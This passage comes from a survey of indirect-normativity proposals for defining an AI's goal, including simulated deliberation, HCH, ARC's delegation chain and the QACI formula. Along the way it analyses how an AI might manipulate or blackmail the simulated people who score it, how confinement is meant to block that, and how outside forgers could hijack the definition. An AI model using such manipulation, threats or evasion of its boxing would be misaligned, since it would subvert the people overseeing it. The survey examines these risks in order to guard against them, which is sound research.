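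In the invented case, knowing U exactly would raise the expected score of an AI with the first set of beliefs only from 0.99 to 0.9905, so it would not dismantle a city for the computing power to work U out. The ignorant AI could raise its expected score from 0.5 to 0.995. An AI therefore has more to gain from computing power when it understands less of its goal at the start.

Nesov saw the danger as a reason to study confinement, which would keep an AI isolated until it had learned what it values. The isolation would have to hold while the AI most wants more hardware. Another reader proposed testing an AI with this kind of goal against basic expectations under controlled conditions. That seems worth doing, because the relevant belief is easy to ask about. An AI that cannot say whether H would object to the death of everyone on Earth isn't ready to act on U. A correct answer would be weaker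 evidence of readiness, since the AI might know what H would think and still fail to connect it with its own goal.

### Influence and threats across the boundary

Because the simulated people score the AI by examining its program, the AI could also choose its behaviour to influence them, a problem Dai raised early on. An AI that can predict their reactions might turn itself into a program that leads them to return an easy goal. For instance, it might compose a brilliant argument for scoring every AI at 1, which anyone who simulated the AI would come across. This could persuade the simulated people even though no signal passes from our world into the simulation. On reflection, Dai thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the simulated people return.

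Nesov replied that the AI has no power over people who don't listen to it. Researchers usually imagine a box that keeps a dangerous AI from influencing the world outside, but Nesov proposed using one to protect the people in the simulation from the AI outside. The simulation should take no input and output its result blindly. The people inside could still build a copy of the outer AI on their own computer, but they have to be careful about running any unsafe AI, so he saw no additional problem. Dai accepted the point.

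The rule is hard to combine with Christiano's single number, because people who never look at the AI can't reward it for curing a disease. Christiano said that they would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, since that is how they control it. Nesov then said that the AI should be able to raise U, but should have no influence over the people while they decide how to calculate it. Similarly, a student is supposed to influence the mark by writing good answers, not by influencing the examiner. The people can finish deliberating, write down a scoring rule, and use it to assess the AI without further judgement from anyone.

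That order of work is safer against manipulation, but it gives up the human oversight Christiano wanted. A person watching the AI could notice a trick that the writers of a fixed rule had not foreseen. On Dai's reading, Christiano meant the separation only as a precaution, which the people inside might relax once they knew enough theory to examine the AI safely, though nobody has said how they would know when they had reached that point.

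A ban on simulating the AI may also be too narrow. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on agreements between parties who cannot communicate, points out that simulation is an inefficient way to reach one. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the calculation never ends. The parties can instead write arguments or formal proofs about each other, and theorems of logic allow such arguments to support themselves without the regress. The people inside might therefore make a bargain with the AI just by thinking carefully about what it would do. To apply Nesov's rule strictly, someone would have to persuade them to avoid reasoning about the AI in detail as well as running it.

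Dai described the scheme as a trade between the AI and the simulated people, and called an AI that behaves well because of such a trade "instrumentally friendly". Earlier discussions had considered bargains between friendly and unfriendly AIs in different possible worlds, and had assumed that humanity would get at best a small share of any world an unfriendly AI controlled. Dai thought that programmers who chose the AI's goal and decision procedure carefully might secure nearly all of such a world. The terms are favourable because nothing in our world is part of the AI's goal, and the simulated people lose nothing if the number is high.

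Bargaining also makes room for threats. Suppose an honestly helpful AI would receive 0.9. It could instead adopt a policy of doing the bare minimum if the people return 1 and torturing everyone on Earth if they don't. The AI can foresee how they would respond, so it does better by threatening them if they would give in, and it helps if they would return 0 to any AI that makes threats. The people inside are therefore safest if they would refuse even when the AI would carry out the threat. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives blackmail as a standard example of a situation in which it would be better to be irrational. Once a threat has been made, giving in is often less harmful than refusing, but somebody known to refuse receives fewer threats. The scheme needs emulated people who care deeply about everyone on Earth, and such people might find it very hard to refuse.

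A 2013 forum post claimed that there was a new argument against Christiano's proposal but didn't describe it. The argument relied on "basilisks", ideas that supposedly expose anyone who thinks about them to threats from a future AI. Yudkowsky had banned the topic from that forum. According to the post, Christiano had agreed that the argument was serious, and readers who knew both subjects could work it out in about five minutes. A plausible reconstruction is that people with an unlimited computer can model any agent that might threaten them, including agents far more capable than they are, and a single successful threat would determine U. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this, so the withheld argument can't be assessed.

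Yudkowsky thought Christiano's approach was on the wrong track, and said he didn't know which problem the post meant. But he warned that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of any AI whose designers had not prepared for it, whether or not the AI's goal was indirect. An AI that considers only the physical effects of its actions would also be vulnerable if it met agents that could credibly commit to a threat. The remedy would be a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which nobody makes threats because nobody gives in to them. No one could yet describe such an equilibrium, and researchers at his institute were working on it.

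Nesov doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between blackmail and ordinary hard bargaining. Another participant asked whether people would even want their own AI to renounce blackmail if it could save Bob from suffering by extorting one dollar from Alice. Nesov advised learning to bargain well and avoiding strong opponents until then. He was not very worried about the people in the simulation, who can notice any danger that critics notice today and have much longer to think about it. He thought the outer AI was more likely to lose a bargain because of a faulty decision theory and in effect give up finding out what its goal was, so he thought it important to understand bargaining before building such an AI.

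In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano argued that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory to the AI. He observed that the formula E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)] doesn't specify how to interpret "do(*a*)". Delegating decision theory is attractive for the same reason as delegating values, but the AI needs some way to make decisions while it looks for a better one. If it makes a binding concession in the meantime, a later, wiser version may be unable to undo it. Nesov's concern about the outer AI therefore still applies, but his answer about the people inside the simulation is good as long as they actually stay away from strong opponents.

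An attacker might also control H directly instead of bargaining. Christiano warned in the essay on formal specifications that a definition based on the simplest program may fail if another agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. Kosoy called this kind of risk "simulation warfare". If such an agent simulates the person whose brain the researchers are recording, the shortest program that fits the recordings might describe that simulation. The agent could then decide what H does next, and so write U itself. A rule against input gives no protection, since the interference is already part of the definition of H. The scenario requires an agent with enormous resources and an interest in the outcome, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

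### Whether the scheme only moves the problem

Mitchell Porter, the critic who compared the plan to a city on the Moon, objected both to the missing hardware and to what the plan lets its supporters leave out. He reduced it to one line of code with two imaginary functions. One turns a researcher into a working model, and the other makes the model solve a given problem, in this case how to build a safe AI. All the difficulty is inside these functions, and nobody had written either. He thought people were preparing for powerful AI by relying on a technology that would come only after it. He could see a use for the plan only in an emergency, if a project had very little time and somehow had immense computing power.

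Porter wanted researchers to study human values directly. As an example, he considered how they would build an AI that was friendly to *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. They would work out how the worm makes choices, decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI, all without using uploads. For humans, he proposed that neuroscientists find out how people make decisions and that theorists then improve that decision procedure by its own standards. He thought this work might occupy several disciplines for a generation, but he expected it to be well under way before anyone could emulate a brain. He also argued that nonhuman AI would most likely exist before brain emulation became possible.

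A participant writing as cousin_it defended the indirect route, arguing that nobody has to upload the researchers by hand because an AI that only does mathematics could search for the program behind the recordings, as in Christiano's definition of H. cousin_it expected clever tricks to solve the method's known problems, such as how to separate the person from the rest of the world. cousin_it also thought a probabilistic answer would be enough and should not need vast computers. People can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and cousin_it found it suspicious that a strong AI supposedly could not. cousin_it wanted to hear about any workable way Porter had to attack the problem directly, but at that point only the indirect problem seemed to have a workable approach.

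Porter's worm example also leaves out a difficulty with humans, who regularly change their minds after reflection. His second step, improving the procedure by its own standards, is the same as the long deliberation. Kosoy later worked on something close to the direct route, in which an AI infers a person's utility function from behaviour by separating what the person wants from the mistakes they make. In one of her examples, an ill person with no time to think picks a homeopathic pill, but with time to reason may work out that conventional medicine is more effective. From enough such cases, the AI should conclude that the person wants to recover and would be better off with the conventional pill.

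Christiano asked what the method would do with a committee that had not yet reached a compromise, since its past decisions wouldn't contain one. He could see no way to recover the compromise except to infer how the members would deliberate and follow that deliberation to its end, which is the indirect method again. Kosoy maintained that a good inference procedure would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone having to specify the setting for it. She also said the exchange had made her think hypothetical deliberation might be a viable way to define an AI's preferences, though one with its own difficulties.

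*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a more philosophical version of the outsourcing charge. Rabinov calls indirect methods "a kicking of the can down the road", because philosophers disagree about how to do ethics as much as about what is right. Some start from virtues, others from duties and others from consequences, so teaching a machine the right method is no easier than teaching it the right answers. This is a fair objection to any plan in which programmers choose the method. In Christiano's plan, the simulated people choose the method, though programmers have to choose whom to simulate.

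The plan replaces the question "What is good?" with "What would this person conclude?", and an AI can collect evidence about a person. Porter was right that this change does not solve any of the philosophical problems, and that powerful nonhuman AI would arrive before emulated brains. But his own programme has not produced a specification of human values either. Christiano later described himself as sceptical of abstractly defined goals in general. He thought they should be at best a fallback if researchers could not get an approach with more direct feedback to work.

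## Definitions that replace the emulated brain (2014 to 2023)

The 2012 definition depends on a model of one recorded brain, and errors in the model might appear only after centuries of thought. Later definitions refer instead to what people would say after an hour or a day in fairly ordinary conditions, and they build a long deliberation by linking many short ones.

### A tree of people with an hour each

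Christiano's next definition was *HCH*, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in January 2016, he imagined a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies:

HCH(*Q*) = the answer Hugh gives to question *Q* when he can put other questions to HCH.

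Christiano thought this was the best precise specification anyone had of "a human's enlightened judgment", although he said it had plenty of problems. To turn it into a goal, programmers could define U(*w*) as the tree's answer when asked how good the world *w* is. The definition also specifies how the people inside divide their work, which the 2012 version left to the first person in the simulation.

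Suppose that each person works for one hour and may ask ten sub-questions, and that the tree has five levels below the first person. The people on the lowest level have no machine. The tree then contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people,

who work 111,111 hours between them, or about 56 years of full-time employment. Let the question be whether a society of emulations should allow its members to copy themselves freely. The Hugh at the top might ask what copying would do to wages, who would pay for the hardware, whether each copy should have a vote, and seven other things. The Hugh who receives the question about votes asks ten more, such as how countries have coped when their electorates grew suddenly. Four levels further down from the top, somebody has to say what happened to one country's parties after one reform, and he may ask ten people on the lowest level for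 facts about it. Each Hugh then combines the ten answers he receives and passes the result up. If his clock stops while he waits, and he sends out all his questions together, no chain of work in the tree takes longer than six hours.

Early readers asked where the consultation ends if its depth is unlimited. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, he creates an infinite tree in which nobody does any work. Any answer then satisfies the definition, which requires only that HCH's answer equal HCH's answer. cousin_it raised a more worrying possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. If every copy of Hugh received this answer from his machine, every copy would give it, and the definition would be satisfied. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique value when questions can circulate forever. He said designers would have to rule out the bad solutions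 themselves and should not expect a method to find the good one.

A limit on depth solves the uniqueness problem, because the people at the bottom must answer without help and their answers determine what everyone above them says. Hugh could also attach to each question a record of the questions that led to it, so that his copies notice when they are going in a circle. However, neither measure stops a persuasive falsehood invented at a lower level from spreading upwards.

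A drawback of short working hours is that no one thinks about anything for long. If Hugh divides his hour among ten sub-questions, he has six minutes to word each question, read the answer and decide what to make of it. The lowest level does 90% of the work, and the people there see only a fragment of the problem. If everyone writes 500 words, the lowest level produces 50 million words, while the Hugh at the top reads 5,000. A scholar who spends ten years on a subject learns which arguments to distrust and may come to see that the original question was confused, whereas every Hugh starts with the same knowledge and can add only what he learns in his hour.

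HCH therefore relies on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces small enough for one person to handle quickly. cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine a larger tree solving, with ten levels and each person working for a day and asking ten questions. That tree would do over a billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to material elsewhere in the tree, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. If so, the understanding would have to be in the notes that people pass to each other, since nobody in the tree would have it. A mistaken moral conclusion from the same procedure would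 be much harder to detect than a mistaken theory of gravity, which can at least be checked against observations.

Developers could try to build some versions of HCH. Christiano defined HCHᴾ for a prediction program *P* as *P*'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Developers would collect answers from the real Hugh, train *P* to predict them, let Hugh consult *P*, and train again on his new answers. Each prediction covers an hour of Hugh's work, so developers can compare it with what he actually does, which is impossible for a century of deliberation. HCHᴾ can never be more capable than *P*, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. He also saw a conflict between power and safety. If Hugh refuses to act on answers he can't understand, the system is more likely to stay true to his judgement, but he gets less out of it.

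### People who choose who should judge for them

By 2021 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and his next definition used people who might actually exist in the near future instead of people in an imaginary tree. It appears in an appendix to the centre's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, whose main subject is how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. ARC described the central difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, an AI that guards a diamond may be able to predict that a thief will take it and leave a picture in front of the camera. Its owners want it to report the theft, even though the video would look fine.

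The appendix asks what people could do with an AI that answered such questions honestly. They could learn whether they would be fed and unhurt tomorrow. They could not learn whether an alien form of life has moral value, because the answer might involve concepts that no human has yet. ARC proposed to reach the harder questions by a series of easy ones:

1. A person considers the people they could hand their judgement to in each of the futures the AI could bring about. By asking the AI what happens to those people over the next 24 hours, they choose the one they trust most, H₁.
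2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose from the same futures, and so obtains H₂.
3. It continues in this way for a long time, until it reaches a last person, H_limit.
4. It takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best.

People would usually choose themselves a day later as their judge. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. If it locks the door, the person eats dinner as usual, and if it doesn't, they miss a meal. The person will prefer to be judged by the future self who had dinner, and can make that choice without knowing anything about the distant future. Somebody who is about to die, or who knows a wiser person, could choose another judge. The AI cannot be sure what will happen tomorrow, so people would choose between probability distributions over judges. ARC thought the resulting questions about how to combine the judges' opinions were difficult but solvable.

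Wei Dai asked Christiano which problems in the 2012 version the new definition was meant to solve. Christiano answered that his main worry was one Dai had raised at the time, that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal. The new definition therefore uses only predictions that should be easy for such an AI. Some are simple predictions about people, and the rest are about the future and are ones any AI would need to make to seek power.

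He worried less about another problem, that the people in the 2012 simulation would be very unlike anyone alive and might therefore reach different conclusions. In the new version, the people live in the real world, with an AI to defend them. He said that ideally nobody in the chain would be able to look around and realise that they were there only to work out somebody's utility function.

The AI does not have to know much about what H_limit will want. It has to keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and use these once they have decided what they want. ARC argued that a hostile AI faces a similar task, since it must gather resources for future copies of itself without knowing exactly how they will use them. This argument relies on the assumptions that keeping people safe takes little effort compared with gathering resources, and that people are content to have AI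 wait while they deliberate. If an AI that ignores human safety could grow much faster, the careful AI would lose the competition and H_limit's opinions would have no effect.

A chain of daily choices also has many chances to go wrong. If each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 risk of going permanently wrong, the chance that none does in a century is below 3%. With a one-in-a-million risk per handover, it is about 96%. ARC accepted the risk as essentially unavoidable, since people without AI also leave decisions to the person they will be the next day. That reply is fair as long as life with the AI resembles life without it, but in ordinary life nobody can search through millions of possible tomorrows for the one that changes a person's mind in a particular way.

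ARC's answer to this kind of manipulation is that the AI should go by what a person concludes on average across futures that looked equally good to him beforehand. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote his life to paperclips. The viewer would notice nothing wrong at any point, so asking him about each day wouldn't reveal the manipulation. But he could have seen thousands of other advertisements, which he had no preference between beforehand, and in nearly all of those futures he finds the paperclip plan bad. Averaging across these futures doesn't require the AI to explain the manipulation or even detect it.

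*Eliciting latent knowledge* also describes a case in which the average misleads: humans might stay sane only in a narrow range of atmospheres and slowly go mad, without noticing, in most others. Averaging over many possible atmospheres would then make madness look like the normal result of reflection. ARC proposes giving more weight to conditions like those in which humans have lived so far. This seems sensible, but someone then has to decide which differences in conditions matter, so the procedure no longer follows from people's daily preferences alone. The averaging also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if it, or a rival, had acted differently. ARC thought answering such questions might remain an open problem even if AIs learned to answer ordinary questions honestly.

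Dai also asked how anyone could find out what H_limit thinks the AI should do today, since H_limit will be busy with their own life. Copying them into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the artificial setting that Christiano wanted to avoid. Christiano replied that each person should only say what they want for their own future. If the AI could not deliver it, the AI would go back and consider a different path, and the people on the failed path would never know it had been rejected.

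Christiano admitted this might break down. People who grow wiser may realise something in their past went badly, but keep quiet because correcting it would mean they never exist. If everyone prefers their own future, the AI has no reason to find a better one. ARC had hoped to have people in one future judge another, so that an AI would gain nothing by making people easy to please, but judges who look for signs of their own world would undermine that too. Christiano said he did not know how to handle the problem and thought it was worse for other approaches.

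ARC presented this version as a rough illustration, whereas the 2012 version was a finished formula. It lets people hand their judgement to a machine but doesn't require them to. A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK* explained that the preference is for people to decide for themselves when AI takes part in their moral deliberation, without having to bring it in early just to keep up with competitors.

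### A question that somebody could have received

Tamsin Leake, who later co-founded the research organisation Orthogonal, went back to precise formulas in 2022. Her inspiration was PreDCA, a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI works out mathematically who its user is and what utility function that user has. Leake found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the right part of the user's mind. Her alternative is the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), in which the user writes down what the AI should do.

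The physical part is simple enough to act out. In her account, the user is a woman called Cindy, who knows about the plan.

1. A program fills a file on Cindy's computer with a gigabyte of random data. This is the *question blob*, *q*. ("Blob" just means a string of bits.)
2. Cindy opens the file, spends a day with it, and saves a file of her own, the *answer blob*, *r*.
3. The AI, which has done nothing so far, starts up. Its goal refers to what Cindy would have written if the file had contained a different text, *q*′, such as "What should the utility function be?"

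What Cindy writes on that day hardly matters. The random file, *q*, is so long that the same data should not occur anywhere else by chance, so it can be used to locate Cindy's desk in a mathematical description of the universe. Leake compared the rest to sending a message back in time to yourself on a particular day. She said that someone could have explained the idea before the industrial revolution, because it doesn't require any AI to extend or improve the user's thinking.

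Physical theories do not describe the world in terms of files, so the definition has to say where the blob is. In the post *QACI*, Leake described a location as an account of how the data is written in the particles of a hard drive or memory chip. The mathematics uses a pair of programs, *f* and *g*. The program *f* splits the complete state of the world at some moment into the blob and everything else, and *g* recombines them. Given *q*′ in place of *q*, *g* produces a world that differs only in the contents of one file. The laws of physics determine what happens next. Cindy reads *q*′, thinks for a day and saves an answer, which a second pair of programs finds in the later state of the world.

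Christiano had worried that the simplest program behind a person's behaviour might describe the whole universe instead of the person. QACI starts from such a description and adds a rule for changing what the person sees. It needs no brain recording, and Cindy keeps her body, room and colleagues. But she knows that she is in a hypothetical interval as soon as she finds a readable message, because a random file would almost never contain one. Christiano wanted to spare the people in his 2021 version that knowledge.

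Contributors to an online discussion of Orthogonal's plans, *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, defended the choice of target. Telling an AI to make diamonds requires a definition of "diamond" that remains valid after any discovery in physics, and they considered writing such a definition harder than pointing to a piece of data that a human wrote. The drawback is that the human receives all the power. If Cindy wanted diamonds above all else, QACI would produce an AI that makes diamonds.

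### From one day to a long reflection

A day is too short to work out what an AI should want, so Leake allowed Cindy to answer with a mathematical expression that refers to another interval. On the first hypothetical day, she writes down some ideas and an expression meaning "whatever I would answer if the file contained these notes". The Cindy who receives the notes begins the same day with no memory of writing them. She makes some progress and refers to a third interval. The process ends when one Cindy returns a finished answer that doesn't refer to another interval. A thousand years of work would take about 365,000 intervals.

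In an answer, Cindy might also request fifty parallel lines of thought with different starting prompts and one more interval to compare the results, or define some other kind of deliberation. She can change the arrangement as she learns which ones work, whereas HCH fixes the shape of the tree in advance.

Cindy's main limit is how much she can read. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, but in ten hours at 250 words a minute she could read only about 150,000 words, less than a thousandth of the file. Leake suggested that the file could begin with a program that builds tools for the next interval, which would let Cindy search the notes and run earlier work without reading it all. Even so, every Cindy must trust notes she has no time to check. Like Hugh, she can't deepen her understanding slowly by staying with a problem, unless a Cindy in an early interval finds a safe way to let somebody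 think for longer.

Other readers asked what would happen if a truck hit Cindy during one of the intervals, or if she dropped a cup on the keyboard and the AI mistook the resulting gibberish for mathematics. Leake proposed sending a thousand slightly different versions of each question and having a program discard damaged answers. This would deal with random accidents but do little about a mistake that Cindy is inclined to make every time.

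A more technical objection concerns answers that refer to QACI itself. Suppose that Cindy answers a question with the formula "1 minus whatever QACI returns for this question". The only consistent value is 0.5, and if answers must be either 0 or 1, no value is consistent. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and a critic argued that the same result prevents QACI from evaluating every formula that mentions QACI. The critic suggested a hierarchy in which answers at one level can refer only to lower levels. In practice, Cindy could put a counter in each question and reduce it by one at every call, much as a depth limit makes HCH well defined. The definition would then have a fixed maximum length, though it could be enormous.

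### The formula

In 2023, Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, wrote out the whole construction in mathematical notation and thought that they had filled in most of the critical details. With several parts left out, their formula for the score of an action is

S(*a*) = Σ P(α) × L(γ | α) × A(*r* | γ(*q*′)) × *u*ᵣ(*a*),

where Σ means that one adds up the product for every combination of α, γ and *r*. The symbols stand for the following:

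- *a* is an action the AI could take, and S(*a*) is its score.
- α is a hypothesis about the universe, consisting of a starting state and the laws by which it develops. P(α) is the weight of that hypothesis, and simpler universes get more.
- γ is a way to locate the question blob *q* in the universe α and replace it. L(γ | α) is its weight, which is larger if the programs *f* and *g* are short and fast.
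- *q*′ is the replacement question, and γ(*q*′) is the world in which the file contains *q*′.
- *r* is a possible answer. A(*r* | γ(*q*′)) is the share of the weight that goes to finding *r* in the future of that world. For each α and γ, these shares add up to 1.
- *u*ᵣ is the scoring function that *r* defines when a computer reads it as mathematics. It gives every action a number from 0 to 1.

The AI looks for the action with the highest S(*a*). Computing the sum is impossible, but the AI only needs to make good guesses about it. Leake found it encouraging that she could make some helpful guesses herself.

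The answer has to be a scoring function because the AI is never certain that it has found the right Cindy. One critic asked why the AI could not simply do what the hypothetical Cindy recommends. Leake replied that it would then have to choose the most likely model of Cindy first and ignore the chance that another model was right. By averaging scores across the models, it can choose an action that looks good under many of them. A scoring function also allows other designs, since Cindy can give the top score to building an obedient assistant that asks real humans what they want.

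### False matches

Leake's *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* gives an earlier, simpler formula and lists ways it could fail. The most basic is that most pairs of programs *f* and *g* that seem to find the blob don't actually find it. They may extract *q* correctly from the real world but return garbage from any world in which the file is different. Each false match has little weight, but there are so many that together they might drown out Cindy.

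An invented case shows how much error the average can tolerate. The AI can cure a disease or cover the solar system with smiley faces. The real Cindy's scoring function gives the cure 0.9 and the faces 0.1. False matches happen to give the cure 0 and the faces 1. If they hold 10% of the weight, the scores are

cure: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

faces: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

and the AI chooses the cure. Its choice changes once false matches hold more than about 44% of the weight. Genuine garbage would be less harmful than this, because random scores would favour the cure about as often as the faces.

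The limits on *u*ᵣ prevent a single false match from returning a score of a trillion and deciding the outcome alone. Leake also considered asking the hypothetical user to compare two actions instead of scoring one, then asking again with the order reversed. False matches would often give inconsistent answers, so preferring the same action both times would be some evidence of a real person.

Leake and Persson added a signature to make false answers rarer. Cindy must attach to her answer a cryptographic hash of the answer and the question together, computed by a deliberately slow procedure. A program that invents an answer instead of finding one in the world would have to compute the hash itself, and slow programs get less weight. The signature also lets the formula recognise a hypothetical answer without using the answer Cindy gave on the real day. Leake and Persson hoped eventually to define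 the hash so that one could check that it had not been computed inside the locating programs, but they did not have such a definition.

The defences all increase the weight on the true location, but nobody has calculated how much it would receive under any version of the formula, so Cindy could end up with 90% of the weight or a billionth. The result may even depend on details such as the programming language used to measure simplicity.

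### Other agents who fake the blobs

Other agents might want to control the AI. An agent later in history could make copies of *q*, surround them with people of its own choosing, and have those people answer in Cindy's place. If these copies were easier to locate than the original, they would receive most of the weight.

Leake's first defence was to require that the question come before the answer and the answer before the AI. The 2023 version implements this requirement with two large collections of data about the world. Cindy's team records one before the question exists and the other just before the AI starts, and the formula has to locate both. Among the places where *f* and *g* work, the formula also gives priority to the closest in time, so it should select the original over copies made later. The AI cannot influence the real Cindy, because her day is over before it starts.

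These rules help against forgers in Cindy's own future. They don't exclude a forger in another universe who simulates her world from the beginning, including the recorded data and the random file. One reader objected that, across all possible universes, somebody would be faking the scenario for every possible string of data. Leake said she was not confident her design could withstand this, and suggested that cryptography might help. The signature now provides some of that protection, but a forger who simulates Cindy faithfully until she answers would have a valid question and plenty of time to compute the hash.

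The problem is a form of "simulation warfare", which threatens any definition that relies on simple programs. QACI is especially vulnerable because it sums over whole universes. Leake later described malign influence on this initial weighting as a strong crux for anyone designing a goal.

A critic suggested limiting the damage by drawing one hypothesis at random and following only its scoring function. If forgers hold 5% of the weight, the AI would then have a 95% chance of following an honest user, whereas averaging lets the forgers influence every decision. But averaging seems safer than this comparison implies. If scores range from 0 to 1, forgers with 5% of the weight can change a choice between two actions only when honest users score the actions within about 0.05 of each other. A random draw would give the forgers a 5% chance of complete control.

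Averaging lets forgers bargain or make threats. Leake and Persson therefore considered replacing the average with a bargaining rule by a researcher known as Diffractor. This rule might make threats less effective, but they left the choice undecided.

Things could also go wrong within an interval, because Cindy's hypothetical world contains everyone else too. One reader imagined somebody there building a hostile AI that realises it is in the hypothetical and writes the answer file itself. Leake said she had to hope this would not happen on that day, and conceded that having a thousand Cindys check each other would probably not stop it. A program that Cindy runs on purpose, because earlier notes recommend it, may be the greater danger. On her profile page, Leake responds to a similar worry by saying that the user has to be careful about what to compute. The user could avoid computations that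 need a lot of computing power, or wait until work in earlier intervals has proved them safe.

### A goal that no AI can yet pursue

*an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series, divides the work into designing a good goal and making an AI that maximises it. QACI addresses only the first task. In Leake's story about Cindy, a program called "aligned-AI-part-2.exe" does the rest, and a critic objected that nobody has any idea how to write it.

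Critics drew different conclusions from this gap. One thought that by the time anyone could give a powerful AI an exact utility function, researchers would also have found better uses for that ability, such as building an AI that accepts correction. Another thought the hard part of alignment was getting an AI to do anything at all without destroying the world, so a perfect goal would contribute little. A third distrusted any clever scheme with many parts, because an intelligent opponent can attack each assumption.

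Leake replied that she would also prefer a simpler plan but did not expect to find one. A sympathetic reader argued that a utility function that led to a good future would be concrete progress even if nobody could give it to an AI yet, because researchers would then know what they were aiming for. That is reasonable if the function is right, but the objections about false matches and forgers leave that uncertain. Nobody can test the function, even on a small scale, without an AI that pursues formal goals.

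Companies train today's models on text, examples and rewards, and this process still has no step at which a developer could insert Leake and Persson's formula as the model's goal.

When Orthogonal began, it named QACI as its main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. Leake later planned a simpler second version, which would not need the random file because it would identify the user as whatever is interacting with the AI's computer. In March 2026 her profile still listed her as Orthogonal's head of research, but the 2023 formalisation still appears to be the fullest published account of QACI. Kosoy's related programme, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents before specifying their goals, has been more visibly active. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organisation that had supported the programme, reported that Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation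 with new funding and that Diffractor had presented a paper at that year's Conference on Learning Theory.

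## Simulated worlds in which people choose how to live (2017 to 2025)

HCH and QACI use simulated people to work out what an AI should do. An AI could also create a simulated society for people to live in, as in the "Nice Place to Live" that Yudkowsky distinguished from CEV. The AI would then need a description of the world to create, rather than a prediction of what simulated people would decide. The proposals differ in how much of human value that description has to contain.

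### A universe built like a video game

In 2017 cousin_it, who had earlier defended Christiano's indirect method, posted a thought experiment about a mismatch between human values and physics. People care about friends, homes and pain, but an AI acts on atoms, or on whatever physicists discover beneath atoms. If its developers ask it to protect life, they have to say which arrangements of matter are alive. cousin_it avoided this problem by imagining a universe that works the way people naively think ours does. This universe is a virtual reality made of polygons and textures, and its designers have coded every interaction between objects.

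Human brains would control avatars in this world from outside, much as players control characters in a game, so the simulated physics would not need enough detail to produce thought. The brains could be biological or emulated, as long as nobody altered them. The plan has three steps:

1. People design the virtual world, including what avatars can do and when a new person comes into existence.
2. They specify the existing brains that will live in it.
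3. They give a powerful AI the goal of making all conscious experience in the universe match those brains living in that world.

A reader illustrated the idea with abortion. In the physical world, an embryo becomes a living being gradually, which is one reason people disagree about ending a pregnancy. In the virtual world, every object could be either alive or not, with nothing in between. A pregnancy would look and feel normal, but the child's brain wouldn't exist until birth, when the AI would quickly make one and connect it to the simulated baby, so ending a pregnancy would harm nobody. cousin_it had hoped the post would provoke ideas like this one.

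Another reader objected that the number of possible virtual worlds is still vast, so the border between good and bad ones would be too complex to describe. cousin_it answered that people can write a video game most players would like, even if they can't write the best possible one. This is a good answer, because the designers need to describe only one acceptable world, whereas a utility function has to rank every outcome the AI might bring about.

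### Why the goal covers all consciousness

An AI that only had to run certain uploaded brains in a certain world forever could do so perfectly and still cause enormous suffering elsewhere, for instance by simulating conscious beings in many scenarios. Under the wider goal, any experience outside the virtual world counts as a failure. With this wider goal, cousin_it was content to let the AI improve itself without limit and consume the rest of the universe.

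Taken literally, the wider goal also gives the AI a reason to kill every conscious being the designers left out of their description, including dogs, whales and any aliens it meets. The designers could exempt these beings, but they would then have to identify them in terms of real physics, which the virtual world was supposed to make unnecessary.

The plan also needs a theory of consciousness, which nobody has. If the theory failed to recognise some kinds of suffering, the AI would be free to cause them. A critic thought this made the plan harder than CEV in at least one respect, because the theory has to work under whatever laws of physics the AI discovers. An AI following CEV could try to work out the hard questions itself, and if it failed it could still build a virtual world. In reply, cousin_it said that for CEV somebody must extract everyone's preferences, extrapolate them, find out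 whether they cohere and relate them to physics, or else teach an AI to do all this. The virtual world needs a link to physics only for consciousness.

cousin_it did not offer the idea as a plan for a friendly AI, and expected people to find something better. It was a lower bound on what they could achieve, an outcome less vague than CEV and better than everyone's death. Before writing the post, cousin_it had known of no halfway specific plan that met that standard. The bound holds only if someone solves the problem of consciousness and finds a sound decision theory for the AI, so it is not a guaranteed minimum.

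A serious drawback is that the inhabitants would have little room for science or for altering their own minds. One reader would not call a world a utopia unless it let people become smarter, settle questions such as how many new lives to create, and act on the answers. cousin_it distrusted such answers because human judgement developed in ordinary situations. Extending it to very strange ones is like taking a messy curve between 0 and 1 and trying to continue it from −100 to 100. There are many ways to do that and no reason to prefer one. If an enhanced version of cousin_it emailed to praise some bizarre state of affairs, the original would give the email little weight. The same argument is a reason to distrust the thousand-year deliberations in the earlier proposals. But if cousin_it is wrong, the virtual world's inhabitants would miss most of what a long future could offer.

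### Many communities and free movement

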